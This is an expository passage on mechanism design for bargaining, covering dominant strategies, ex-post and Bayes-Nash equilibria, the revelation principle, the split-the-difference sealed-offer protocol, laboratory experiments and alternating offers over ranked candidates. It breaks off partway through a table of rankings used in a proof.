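# Why bargaining rules rarely have dominant strategies or ex-post equilibria

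## What counts as a dominant strategy or an ex-post equilibrium

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and use it in their own interest. Economists apply it to auctions, taxes, public works and the regulation of monopolies. They also apply it to bargaining, where two or more people try to agree on a deal and each knows better than the others what the deal is worth to her. Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in the 1960s and 1970s, and he shared the 2007 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for this work with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

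Private information makes bargaining hard because a person who admits that she badly wants a thing usually pays more for it. So people shade their offers, and some deals that would have suited both sides fall through. A designer would like rules that give each participant a course of action that serves her best whatever the others do, or at least whatever the others turn out to know. Many familiar ways of bargaining offer no such course of action, and for some problems no rules can offer one unless the designer gives up something else she wants. The sale of a single house is enough to make these claims precise.

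### One house and two hidden numbers

The house is worth $s$ to its owner and $b$ to a possible buyer. If they trade at price $p$, the seller gains $p - s$ and the buyer gains $b - p$. If they do not trade, both gain zero. A participant's type is what she privately knows, so the seller's type is $s$ and the buyer's type is $b$. Values are private when each person's value depends only on her own type. If the buyer learns that the seller is desperate to move, she will bargain harder, but the house is still worth $b$ to her.

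A mechanism, or protocol, is a set of rules that specify what each participant may do and how their actions determine the outcome and payments. Haggling by email until Friday is a mechanism, and so is having each participant submit one price in a sealed envelope. In a direct mechanism, participants only report their types, truthfully or not.

A strategy is a function that assigns an action to each type a participant might have, such as "ask for a tenth more than the house is worth to me". If the protocol runs over several rounds, an action is a complete plan for responding to anything the others might do.

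### Three standards for a good strategy

A solution concept is a rule for predicting which strategies people will play in a game. Write $u_i(x_i, x_{-i}; t_i)$ for the payoff of participant $i$ when her type is $t_i$, she does $x_i$ and the others do $x_{-i}$. Write $\sigma_i(t_i)$ for the action that her strategy prescribes for type $t_i$. The strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any other whatever the others do:

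$$u_i(\sigma_i(t_i), x_{-i}; t_i) \;\ge\; u_i(x_i', x_{-i}; t_i) \quad \text{for every } t_i,\ x_i' \text{ and } x_{-i}.$$

An ex-post equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, such that if the others follow theirs, no one would want to change hers after learning everyone's type:

$$u_i(\sigma_i(t_i), \sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}); t_i) \;\ge\; u_i(x_i', \sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}); t_i) \quad \text{for every } i,\ t_i,\ t_{-i} \text{ and } x_i'.$$

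In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium each strategy is best only on average, given the others' strategies and shared beliefs about how likely each type is:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(\sigma_i(t_i), \sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}); t_i)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(x_i', \sigma_{-i}(t_{-i}); t_i)\big] \quad \text{for every } i,\ t_i \text{ and } x_i',$$

where the average runs over the others' types $t_{-i}$.

The order of strength follows from the inequalities. A dominant strategy is best against every action, so it is best against the particular actions $\sigma_{-i}(t_{-i})$, and a set of dominant strategies is therefore an ex-post equilibrium. An inequality that holds at every combination of types also holds on average, whatever the weights. So an ex-post equilibrium is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for every specification of probabilities, as Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues (2001), in *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial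 Auctions*, point out. (In many settings something close to the converse also holds, and economists who distrust assumptions about beliefs value ex-post equilibrium for that reason.)

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) illustrates the difference between ex-post and Bayes-Nash equilibrium with a sale. The object is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to the seller and either 100 or 20 dollars to the buyer, and each trader thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A seller who values the object at 0 or a buyer who values it at 100 is eager, and a seller who values it at 80 or a buyer who values it at 20 is reluctant. Each trader reports privately to a mediator. If both report that they are eager, they trade at 50 dollars. If only one does, they trade with probability 5/6, at the value the other trader reported. If neither does, they do not trade.

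An eager seller who tells the truth earns 50 against an eager buyer and $5/6 \times 20 \approx 16.67$ against a reluctant one. The two types are equally likely, so he averages 33.33. If he pretends to be reluctant, he earns $5/6 \times 80 \approx 66.67$ against an eager buyer and nothing against a reluctant one, which gives the same average, so he has no reason to lie. The same calculation applies to an eager buyer, and a reluctant trader who posed as eager would trade only at a loss. Truth-telling is therefore a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

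If the seller learns that the buyer is eager, he earns 50 by telling the truth and 66.67 by lying, so truth-telling is not an ex-post equilibrium. Even a small change in the odds can make lying more profitable. If the seller puts the chance of an eager buyer at 0.6, he earns 36.67 on average by telling the truth and 40 by lying.

### Testing one combination of types at a time

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, such that nobody gains by changing hers alone, in a game where everyone knows everyone's payoffs. For any one combination of types, say a seller at 0.3 and a buyer at 0.7, the ex-post inequality is the condition for a Nash equilibrium in the game the two would play if both numbers were public. Since the inequality must hold at every combination, a set of strategies is an ex-post equilibrium exactly when its actions form a Nash equilibrium at every combination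 of types. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) gives the test in this form.

With this test, one can prove that no ex-post equilibrium exists by checking a handful of type combinations. Each combination may well have its own Nash equilibrium. But a participant sees only her own type, so she must act the same way in every combination where her type is the same. The equilibria of those combinations may require different actions from her.

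Suppose the buyer can view the house on only one day of the weekend, and the seller must choose one day to stay in without knowing which day she is free. The buyer comes on her free day whatever he does, and he wants to be there when she comes. If she is free on Saturday, the only Nash equilibrium has both of them there on Saturday, and likewise for Sunday. The seller has just one type, so his strategy names one day, and that day is wrong for one of the buyer's two types. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because against a Saturday buyer it does worse than choosing Saturday. The game therefore has no ex-post equilibrium. It does have a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which the seller stays in on the likelier day. Ordinary finite games, by contrast, always have a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, as John Nash proved.

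### An auction that has a dominant strategy

Nisan remarks in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that dominant strategies and ex-post equilibria both seem too good to be true, and that one would not expect to find them in the usual game. But a designer can sometimes choose a game that has them. The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

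Suppose three buyers value the house at 18, 21 and 24, in tens of thousands of dollars. If they all bid their values, the buyer at 24 wins, pays 21 and gains 3. If she had bid 22, she would still have paid 21. If she had bid 20, she would have lost the house and gained nothing. The buyer at 21 could win by bidding 25, but he would pay 24 and lose 3.

In general, let $p$ be the highest of the other bids. Whatever she bids, a bidder either gets the house at price $p$ or gets nothing. She wants the house if it is worth more than $p$ to her, and a bid equal to her value wins it in exactly that case. (If her value equals $p$, she does not care.) The argument does not depend on how the others chose their bids. If the buyer who values the house at 18 irrationally bids 30, the buyer who values it at 24 is still right to bid 24, because winning would have cost her 30.

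Honest bidding is neither a dominant strategy nor an ex-post equilibrium in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid. The buyer who values the item at 24 gains nothing by bidding 24, but she gains 2 by bidding 22 when the others honestly bid 18 and 21. How far below 24 she should bid depends on the rival's bid of 21, which she cannot see.

Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction because somebody else's bid sets the price the winner pays. When one buyer bargains with one seller, there is no other bidder. Unless the price is fixed before they speak, it has to depend on what they say, and each would like to move it in their own favor.

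### Where the two concepts part, and where they coincide

If the bidders in a second-price auction announce their bids publicly, one after another, bidding truthfully is no longer a dominant strategy for the first bidder, as Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022) show in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*. For example, suppose the house is worth 10 to her, and the second bidder plans to bid 9 if she bids exactly 10 and 0 otherwise. Bidding 10 wins her the house for 9, a gain of 1, while bidding 11 wins it for nothing, a gain of 10. Truth-telling is still an ex-post equilibrium, because a second bidder who bids his value makes the same bid whatever the first bidder announces.

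The difference comes entirely from the second bidder's odd plan, which no honest bidder of any type would carry out. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski 2016) describes ex-post equilibrium, very roughly, as a case where truth-telling is dominant as long as the others avoid "crazy" strategies. Nisan proves an exact version of this. If we remove every action that no type uses in an ex-post equilibrium, the equilibrium strategies are dominant in the remaining game.

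In a direct mechanism, participants only report types, so any report another participant can make is one that an honest participant of some type would make. Suppose truth-telling is an ex-post equilibrium, and take any reports $r_{-i}$ by the others. Telling the truth is best for participant $i$ when the others' types really are $r_{-i}$ and they report them honestly. With private values, her payoff depends only on her own type and the reports, so telling the truth is also best against $r_{-i}$ when the others are lying. Since this holds for every $r_{-i}$, truth-telling is a dominant strategy.

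The step from "the others have these types" to "the others merely report them" relies on private values. It fails when a false report could mislead her about what the house is worth, as it could in the auctions that *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Chung and Ely, 2019) studies.

This equivalence holds for truth-telling only. A direct mechanism can have other ex-post equilibria that are not dominant. *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (Rozen and Smorodinsky 2018) gives an example with two goods, A and B, and two bidders. The bidders report a value for each good and for the pair, and each pays whatever loss her winnings cause the other. Bidder 1 always reports zero for B alone, bidder 2 always reports zero for A alone, and both are otherwise honest. Bidder 2's zero makes the price to bidder 1 of B alone the same as the price of both goods. Bidder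 1 therefore never prefers to buy B alone, so her false zero does her no harm, and the same holds for bidder 2. If bidder 2 were honest, B alone might be cheap and bidder 1's zero could make her miss a good purchase, so her strategy is not dominant.

### From one protocol to all of them

The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check the endless ways to bargain over a house one at a time. If a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, a direct mechanism can produce the same outcome with truth-telling as the equilibrium. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several researchers, including Myerson, independently extended it to Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

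To prove it, take any mechanism and an equilibrium $\sigma$ of it. In a new mechanism, each participant reports a type to a trusted mediator, who then plays the old mechanism for everyone, taking the action $\sigma_i(t_i)$ for a participant who reports $t_i$. If everyone is honest, the outcome and payments are the same as before. If a participant of type $t_i$ reports $t_i'$ instead, the mediator takes the action $\sigma_i(t_i')$ for her. She could have taken that action herself in the old mechanism, and she would not have gained by it because $\sigma$ was an equilibrium. The argument works for all three solution concepts, and honest reporting is the same kind of equilibrium in the new mechanism as $\sigma$ was in the old one.

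Suppose someone proves that no truthful direct mechanism sells the house whenever it should change hands while meeting certain other conditions. Then no possible protocol does so in equilibrium, because this construction would turn any that did into a direct mechanism that the proof rules out. For the house, the proof only has to consider a few functions of $s$ and $b$, namely the chance of a sale and the payments, and the inequalities that ensure neither person gains by lying.

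The principle and the equivalence for private values together imply, as Nisan states in a corollary, that a direct mechanism can reach in dominant strategies any outcome that some protocol reaches in ex-post equilibrium. A designer who settles for ex-post equilibrium therefore gains no new outcomes, and a proof that rules out dominant strategies for every mechanism also rules out ex-post equilibria. She may need less communication, since Dobzinski and colleagues show that dominant-strategy protocols need exponentially more of it in some auctions of many items. Communication is not a concern in the house sale, where each type is a single number and easy to report.

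The revelation principle does not imply that if one protocol lacks dominant strategies or an ex-post equilibrium, every protocol does. For example, the first-price auction has no dominant strategies, but the second-price auction has them and sells to the same buyer. To show that a particular protocol has no ex-post equilibrium, one applies the Nash test to that protocol, but a claim about every protocol has to be proved using direct mechanisms. The principle also does not guarantee that truth-telling is the only equilibrium, so people may still settle on a worse one.

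### What a designer asks for besides honesty

An outcome is efficient if it has the largest total value. In the house sale, that means trading exactly when $b > s$. The price does not affect efficiency because it only moves money from one person to the other. The gains from trade are $b - s$ when the two trade and zero when they do not.

Participation is voluntary if no one ends up worse off than with no deal, but whether rules meet this condition can depend on when it is judged. Suppose the buyer must pay a fee of 0.05 to negotiate over a house worth 0.9 to her. Knowing only her own type, she may well expect to gain more than the fee on average, in which case participation is voluntary in the interim sense. But if the seller turns out to want 0.95, she has paid 0.05 for nothing, so the rules fail the stricter ex-post condition, which applies after all types are known.

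The last condition is budget balance, which requires payments to sum to zero, so the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. Weak budget balance allows money to be left over, for instance with a broker, but does not allow outsiders to add any. A rule that forbids all trade satisfies voluntary participation and budget balance but loses every gain from trade, so the conditions are interesting only in combination.

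To measure the waste, economists need to know how often each pair of values occurs. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, model the two values as independent random variables. Each trader knows only her own value and can infer nothing from it about the other's. The running example from here on is the simplest case, in which both values are uniform between 0 and 1.

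Take a buyer with value $b$. The seller's value is below hers with probability $b$, and when it is, the average gap between them is $b/2$. Efficient trade with this buyer is therefore worth $b^2/2$ on average. Averaging over all buyers gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{b^2}{2}\, db = \frac{1}{6}.$$

In half of all pairs, the buyer values the house more than the seller does, and those pairs gain 1/3 on average by trading, so an efficient protocol creates 1/6 per pair on average. If 1 stands for 600,000 dollars, that is 100,000 dollars per pair, or 200,000 per sale. No protocol can do better, because any further sale would give the house to someone who values it less. With dominant strategies or an ex-post equilibrium, the traders' behaviour doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, and we need it only to calculate how much of the 1/6 they lose. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium it also affects their behaviour,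 since each trader chooses her offer by averaging over the values the other might have.

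## Sealed offers with the price set halfway between them

The most direct way to let both traders influence the price is to split the difference between their offers. The buyer seals a bid $x$ in one envelope and the seller seals an ask $y$ in another. If the bid is at least the ask, the house sells at the midpoint, $(x+y)/2$. Otherwise, the seller keeps the house and nobody pays anything. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this protocol, which economists call a double auction or the sealed-bid mechanism, in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983).

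Setting the price halfway between the offers automatically satisfies two of the designer's conditions. The budget balances because the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. And since the price lies between the two offers, a buyer who never bids above her value cannot lose by taking part, and neither can a seller who never asks below his. The remaining questions are whether either trader has a clear best offer and how many worthwhile trades fail to happen.

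### No bid is best against every ask

Suppose the house is worth 0.8 to the buyer and the seller asks 0.3. Any bid of 0.3 or more gets her the house, but the price rises by half of anything she bids above 0.3. Her best bid is therefore 0.3, for a gain of 0.5. If the seller asks 0.5 instead, her best bid is 0.5, for a gain of 0.3. Neither bid is best in both cases. She loses the house if she bids 0.3 when the seller asks 0.5, and she pays 0.4 instead of 0.3 if she bids 0.5 when the seller asks 0.3.

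A buyer with value $b$ who bids $x$ against an ask of $y$ gets $b - (x+y)/2$ if $x \ge y$ and zero otherwise. If $y$ is below $b$, her payoff falls as $x$ rises above $y$, so her only best bid is $x = y$. Since her best bid depends on the ask, no buyer whose value is above zero has a dominant strategy. The same argument works for the seller, whose only best ask against a bid above his value is that bid.

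In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines only whether they win. When the price is set halfway between two sealed offers, each offer also affects the price, so a trader's best offer depends on the other side's offer.

### Every ex-post equilibrium has a single price

Ex-post equilibrium is a weaker requirement than dominance, because the buyer's bid only has to be best against each ask that some type of seller makes. Let $\beta(b)$ be the bid of a buyer with value $b$ and $\alpha(s)$ the ask of a seller with value $s$, and suppose these strategies form an ex-post equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

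Wherever trade occurs, $\beta(b)$ and $\alpha(s)$ must be equal. If the bid were higher, a buyer who learned the seller's type would wish she had bid his ask and paid less.

Suppose two pairs would trade at different prices. Ann would buy from Carl with both offering 0.4, and Beth would buy from Dan with both offering 0.6. If Beth met Carl instead, she would still bid 0.6 and he would still ask 0.4, because each knows only their own value. They would then trade with unequal offers, which cannot happen in an ex-post equilibrium. All trade must therefore take place at one price $p$.

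A buyer who values the house above $p$ has to bid $p$, or she would regret missing a seller who asks $p$. A buyer who values it below $p$ has to bid less, and it matters how much less. Say $p$ is 0.5 and a buyer at 0.4 honestly bids 0.4. A seller who values the house at 0.1 asks 0.5 and fails to sell. Once he learned her type, he would wish he had asked 0.4. Only a bid so low that no seller would want to accept it removes this regret, and in the running example, where values lie between 0 and 1, that means a bid of 0. In the same way a seller whose value is above $p$ has to ask 1. So the strategies are:

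- The buyer bids $p$ if $b \ge p$, and 0 otherwise.
- The seller asks $p$ if $s \le p$, and 1 otherwise.

These do form an ex-post equilibrium, for any $p$ between 0 and 1. If both offer $p$, either one could improve the price only by losing the deal. If the buyer bids $p$ and the seller asks 1, she could get the house only by bidding at least 1, and he could sell it only for $p$ or less, which is below his value. If she bids 0 and he asks $p$, she would have to pay at least $p$, which is more than the house is worth to her, and he would have to give it away. If she bids 0 and he asks 1, she would again have to bid at least 1 and he would again have to give the house away. (There is also a degenerate equilibrium in which every buyer bids 0, every seller asks 1 and nobody ever trades.)

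The protocol has ex-post equilibria, but the offers don't set the price in any of them. Each offer amounts to a yes or a no to a price $p$ that both traders had in mind beforehand, so the protocol works as a fixed price. Any rule for this sale that has dominant strategies, a balanced budget and voluntary participation must also amount to a fixed price. With $p = 1/2$, a quarter of all pairs trade and gain 1/2 on average. The average gain over all pairs is therefore 1/8, which is 75% of the 1/6 that efficient trade would create. Any other price gives a smaller average gain, $p(1-p)/2$.

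Unlike a fixed-price mechanism, these rules do not specify the price $p$. If the buyer has 0.4 in mind and the seller has 0.6 in mind, they never trade, whatever the house is worth to either of them.

### The linear equilibrium

To get offers that vary with the traders' values, Chatterjee and Samuelson used Bayes-Nash equilibrium, which only requires each offer to be best on average over the other trader's possible values. In the uniform example, a short calculation gives an equilibrium in which each trader's offer is a linear function of their value.

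Suppose the buyer expects asks spread evenly from a lowest ask $a$ over a range of width $w$. A bid of $x$ meets a share $(x-a)/w$ of those asks. The asks that it meets average $(a+x)/2$, so the price averages $(3x+a)/4$, and her expected gain is

$$\frac{x-a}{w}\left(b - \frac{3x+a}{4}\right).$$

A higher bid makes a trade more likely but raises the price. Setting the derivative of the buyer's expected profit to zero gives her best bid, $x = \tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{3}a$, where $b$ is her value and $a$ is the lowest ask she expects. If sellers were honest, the lowest ask would be 0 and her best bid would be two thirds of her value, so honesty is not a Bayes-Nash equilibrium either. By the same reasoning, if a seller with value $s$ expects the highest bid to be $h$, his best ask is $y = \tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{3}h$.

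The two expectations now have to fit together. The lowest ask comes from a seller with value 0, so $a = h/3$. The highest bid comes from a buyer with value 1, so $h = 2/3 + a/3$. The solution is $a = 1/4$ and $h = 3/4$, and therefore

$$x = \tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{12}, \qquad y = \tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The bid is at least as high as the ask exactly when $b - s \ge 1/4$. The formula gives a bid above the buyer's value only when $b < 1/4$, and this does her no harm because such a bid is below every ask.

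The gap $g = b - s$ has density $1-g$ for positive $g$, so the average gain per pair is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{9}{64},$$

about 84% of 1/6, and no protocol does better in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of this example. On the scale where 1 stands for 600,000 dollars, the traders create 84,375 dollars per pair out of a possible 100,000. Only 28% of pairs trade, where 50% should, but the sales that fall through are the ones with the least to gain.

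The linear equilibrium beats every one-price equilibrium, but each offer is optimal only on average over the other trader's possible values. For example, a buyer with value 0.8 bids about 0.62 and a seller with value 0.3 asks 0.45, so they trade at about 0.53. If the buyer had known the seller's value, she would have bid 0.45. The average also depends on what each trader believes about the other. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) gives the linear equilibrium for a case where the seller's value is uniform between 0 and 100 and the buyer's is uniform between 0 and 200. There a seller with value 30 asks 70, but he would ask 45 if the buyer's value also stopped at 100. A seller who is wrong about the distribution of buyers' values therefore asks the wrong price, whereas a seller who follows a one-price strategy doesn't need to know that distribution.

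### Walking away from a deal that both can see

Suppose the house is worth 300,000 dollars to the buyer and 180,000 to the seller. In the linear equilibrium, the buyer bids 250,000 and the seller asks 270,000, so there is no sale. Once they see each other's offers, each can infer the other's value and see that a sale would have given them a combined gain of 120,000 dollars, but the rules no longer allow one.

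Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, put the probability of this outcome at 7/32, or more than one pair in five. They add that with probability 7/16 at least one trader knows before the envelopes are opened that there will be no sale. These traders are buyers with values below 1/4 and sellers with values above 3/4, and they lose nothing by proposing some other procedure.

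If the traders expect to bargain again after a failed round, a low bid no longer risks losing the house for good, and a high bid reveals something about the buyer's value. The best first-round offers change, and the linear strategies may no longer be an equilibrium. Ausubel and colleagues note that even some conversation before the offers are sealed may upset these strategies. The 84% is therefore what traders can get if they commit to a single silent round, which is hard to do.

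### Which equilibrium to predict

The linear equilibrium is one of infinitely many. The one-price equilibria are also Bayes-Nash equilibria, and they yield between 0 and 1/8 per pair, depending on the price. Theorists single out the linear equilibrium because it is simple and, in the uniform example, earns the traders the most. Neither reason explains how two strangers who meet once would both come to play it, and Chatterjee and Samuelson themselves discussed whether the Nash concept was appropriate for their game.

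The problem remains in simpler settings. Possajennikov and Saran (2023), in *(In)efficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, study the same protocol when the seller's value is 10 or 70 and the buyer's is 30 or 90, each with even odds. One equilibrium is fully efficient. The seller at 10 and the buyer at 30 both offer 30, the seller at 70 and the buyer at 90 both offer 70, and every pair trades except a seller at 70 and a buyer at 30, who have nothing to gain from trading. The seller at 10 then earns 20 or 40, which averages 30. If he asked 70 instead, he would earn 60 half the time, which also averages 30, so he is indifferent between the two offers. The seller at 70 and the buyer at 30 earn nothing. The same game also has an equilibrium with no trade. Equilibrium theory thus allows any level of efficiency from zero to 100%, and Possajennikov and Saran conclude that it gives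 no clear prediction.

Ausubel and colleagues report that when $m$ buyers and $m$ sellers all submit sealed offers and the price equates supply and demand, competition limits how much traders misstate their values. In any equilibrium, the misstatement shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ and the waste in proportion to $1/m^2$, so both are largest with one buyer and one seller.

### What people do with sealed offers

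Experiments matter more here than usual because theory leaves so much open. Radner and Schotter reported eight in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989). Subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and on the whole their offers resembled those in the linear equilibrium. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two more experiments of 50 rounds, in settings where theory predicts heavy shading, and the offers again lay close to the equilibrium lines.

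Sopher and Sopher (2012), in *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information*, tested the uniform example with 18 people who traded for 49 rounds, with values between 0 and 100 and a new random partner each round. They captured 73% of the available gains, against 84% in theory, even though they shaded their offers less than in the linear equilibrium. In lines fitted to the offers, a buyer's bid rose by 0.87 for each extra unit of value and a seller's ask by 0.91, compared with 0.67 for both in the equilibrium. Offers exactly on the fitted lines would have captured more than 90% of the gains, so much of the loss presumably came from offers that strayed from them. The experiment was a single session, and the paper is marked as preliminary.

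Even a perfect match with the equilibrium lines would not prove that traders reason as the equilibrium assumes. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) considers people who reason only a step or two ahead. A level-1 trader supposes that the other side's offers are random, and a level-2 trader supposes that the other side is level-1. The best-reply formulas above give their offers. A level-1 buyer expects asks from 0 upwards and bids $\tfrac{2}{3}b$, while a level-1 seller expects bids up to 1 and asks $\tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{3}$. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. A level-2 buyer expects asks from 1/3 upwards and bids $\tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{9}$, while a level-2 seller asks $\tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{2}{9}$.

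In a group of one quarter level-1 traders and three quarters level-2 traders, the average bid is $\tfrac{2}{3}b + \tfrac{1}{12}$ and the average ask is $\tfrac{2}{3}s + \tfrac{1}{4}$. These averages exactly match the linear equilibrium, although no one in the group plays it. Possajennikov and Saran (2018) point out this coincidence in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, and it is why they distrust the earlier agreement between theory and data.

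Their own game with two values per side distinguishes better between the explanations, because its most efficient equilibrium does not resemble a sloped line. In 16 sessions, 272 subjects played it for 40 rounds, some of them with slightly different values that allow efficient equilibria in which every type earns something. With the values above and only human players, sellers with value 10 and buyers with value 90 traded 85% of the time. Sellers at 70 and buyers at 90 traded 55% of the time, and sellers at 10 and buyers at 30 only 44%. All three rates would be 100% in the efficient equilibrium. With the other set of values, the rates for the corresponding pairs were 95%, 62% and 48%.

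In a further treatment each subject had a one-in-four chance of facing a computer that offered its true value. Subjects' offers hardly changed, although in theory the computer should lead people to shade more and eliminate the efficient equilibrium. The subjects had never found that equilibrium even without the computer. A model in which people gradually shift towards offers that have worked for them fitted the data better than any equilibrium.

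People also shade their offers when doing so cannot increase their profit. Parco and Murphy tested a version in which an outsider adds the difference between bid and ask to every sale, so that the buyer in effect pays the seller's ask and the seller in effect receives the buyer's bid. The budget no longer balances, but a trader's own offer now decides only whether there is a deal, as in a second-price auction, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Subjects in an earlier experiment had shaded anyway, possibly because they had not understood the payoffs. Parco and Murphy therefore told 40 students in plain terms that their own offers affected only whether a deal took place. The students still shaded over 50 rounds. A dominant strategy makes behavior easy to predict in theory, but people who are used to haggling may take a long time to accept that honesty is best for them.

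### Talking before bidding

People who talk before bidding can get more than 84% of the possible gains from trade. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002), pairs who talked before sealing their offers did better than any equilibrium allows, especially when they met face to face. They used what the study calls "dyadic" strategies, in which the two sides agree on a single price that reflects both their values and both bid it. These strategies resemble a one-price equilibrium, except that each pair picks its own $p$, so it can trade when a price chosen in advance would have been too high or too low. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) reports that written messages often had the same effect.

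By the revelation principle, the ceiling of 9/64 on expected gains from trade also applies to the equilibria of talk followed by sealed offers. Selfish traders could not sustain a higher average, because a buyer who can get a lower price by understating her value during the conversation has reason to do so. Pairs who beat the ceiling must include people who told the truth when lying would have earned them more.

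Whether they do so seems to depend on trust. In *Trust and Truth* (2009), Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues had anonymous pairs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if neither does. The same pairs then bargained with sealed offers. Talk raised efficiency substantially among pairs who had cooperated, but made no significant difference when one of them had defected. People who had cooperated also lied more about their values to a partner who had betrayed them.

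Other results are less encouraging. In the 2018 version of their study, Possajennikov and Saran found that face-to-face talk helped, but enough people misstated their values that some pairs failed to agree on deals that would have suited both. Sopher and Sopher's subjects, who talked through computer chat, captured 81% of the gains if they talked before learning their values and 70% if they talked afterwards, compared with 73% for pairs who did not talk. Each figure again comes from one session, so the gap between 70% and 73% means little.

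Sopher and Sopher also tried a formal alternative proposed by Adam and Ehud Kalai, in which traders could agree to report their values and split the gain equally. About 55% of pairs did. Efficiency rose to 87% when traders chose whether to use the scheme before learning their values, and to 82% when they chose afterwards. The scheme works only if both true values are revealed after the sale, so that nobody can profit from a false report. An experimenter can reveal them, but a house buyer can keep understating what the house is worth to her.

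## Offers made in turn when rankings or deadlines are hidden

Sealed offers give each side a single move, but most bargaining goes back and forth, and every offer or refusal can reveal something to the other side. Nejat Anbarci introduced a simple back-and-forth protocol in 1993, and Erlich, Hazon and Kraus (2018), in *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences*, study what happens when neither side knows the other's preferences.

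Suppose Nora and Omar have to agree on which of $m$ candidates to hire. Each ranks the candidates without ties, and this ranking is their type. Both would rather hire any of the candidates than nobody. Nora starts by naming a candidate. If Omar accepts, they hire that person. If he refuses, that candidate is eliminated and Omar names one of the others, whom Nora can accept or refuse. They keep taking turns, and if only one candidate remains, they hire that one. The bargaining lasts at most $m$ rounds.

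Rankings don't show how much anyone gains, so there is no total value to maximise. The usual requirement instead is that no other candidate would suit both parties better.

### What a refusal is worth

With six candidates, Omar responds to offers in rounds 1, 3 and 5, so he can refuse three times. Nora responds in rounds 2 and 4, and in round 6 she has to take whoever is left, so she can refuse twice. In general, each can refuse $(m-1)/2$ times if $m$ is odd. If $m$ is even, whoever makes the first offer can refuse $m/2 - 1$ times and the other can refuse $m/2$ times. Either way, they have $m-1$ refusals in total, exactly enough to eliminate all but one candidate.

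Someone who refuses only their least favourite candidates, and never offers one of them, cannot end up with one. Omar can therefore rule out his bottom three, and Nora her bottom two. Erlich and colleagues conclude that two rational people never hire a candidate whom either of them could have ruled out.

### When both rankings are known

With three candidates, A, B and C, each person can refuse once. If Nora ranks them A, B, C and Omar ranks them C, B, A, each can block the other's favourite, so they hire B.

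Now suppose Omar's ranking is B, A, C, so that both like C least. Nora should open by offering C. Omar has to use his only refusal on C, and that leaves the choice between A and B to her. If he offers A, she accepts, and if he offers B, she refuses and gets A. If she had opened with A, he would have refused, and she could have got B at best.

This reasoning leads to a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium from every position the bargaining could reach, even positions nobody expects to reach. This requirement rules out threats that a person would not want to carry out.

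Erlich and colleagues show that the same idea works for a list of any length. If there is a candidate whom both people could still rule out, the proposer offers that one, so that the other has to use a refusal on somebody neither wants. Otherwise, the proposer offers whoever the other likes least. The other accepts only if the offer is at least as good as what they would get by refusing. Anbarci had already shown that the equilibrium result is unique and that no other candidate suits both better.

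If you read down both rankings at the same speed and stop as soon as at least one name has appeared in both, you will have one or two such names, and the equilibrium result is always among them. This is the Rational Compromise rule, which economists designed for an arbitrator.

People often seem to reach the equilibrium outcome without playing the equilibrium strategies. In *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024) had 150 people use the protocol to choose one of seven venues for a company retreat, with both rankings visible. When people bargained with each other, the equilibrium venue was the most common result in eight of ten cases, but fewer than a fifth of their offers matched the equilibrium strategy. They settled after 2.2 offers on average, whereas two people following the strategy would have gone through all seven. An automated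 negotiator that followed the strategy got significantly better venues than people in the same role in seven of the ten cases.

### How the proof sets two equilibria against each other

When rankings are private, Nora's strategy can depend only on her own ranking and Omar's only on his. Erlich and colleagues define an ex-post subgame perfect equilibrium as strategies that pass the Nash test at every pair of rankings and from every position, including the start. At each pair of rankings, such strategies would have to form a subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with known rankings. That game has a unique result, so each pair of rankings determines whom Nora and Omar hire. To prove that no such strategies exist, it is enough to find two pairs of rankings whose results give one person a reason to act as if she had a different ranking.

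The proof uses six candidates, numbered 1 to 6, and these rankings:

| Ranking | Best to worst | Can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's own | 6, 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Nora's pretended | 6, 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| Omar's own | 4, 5, 3, 6, 2, 1 | 6, 2, 1 |

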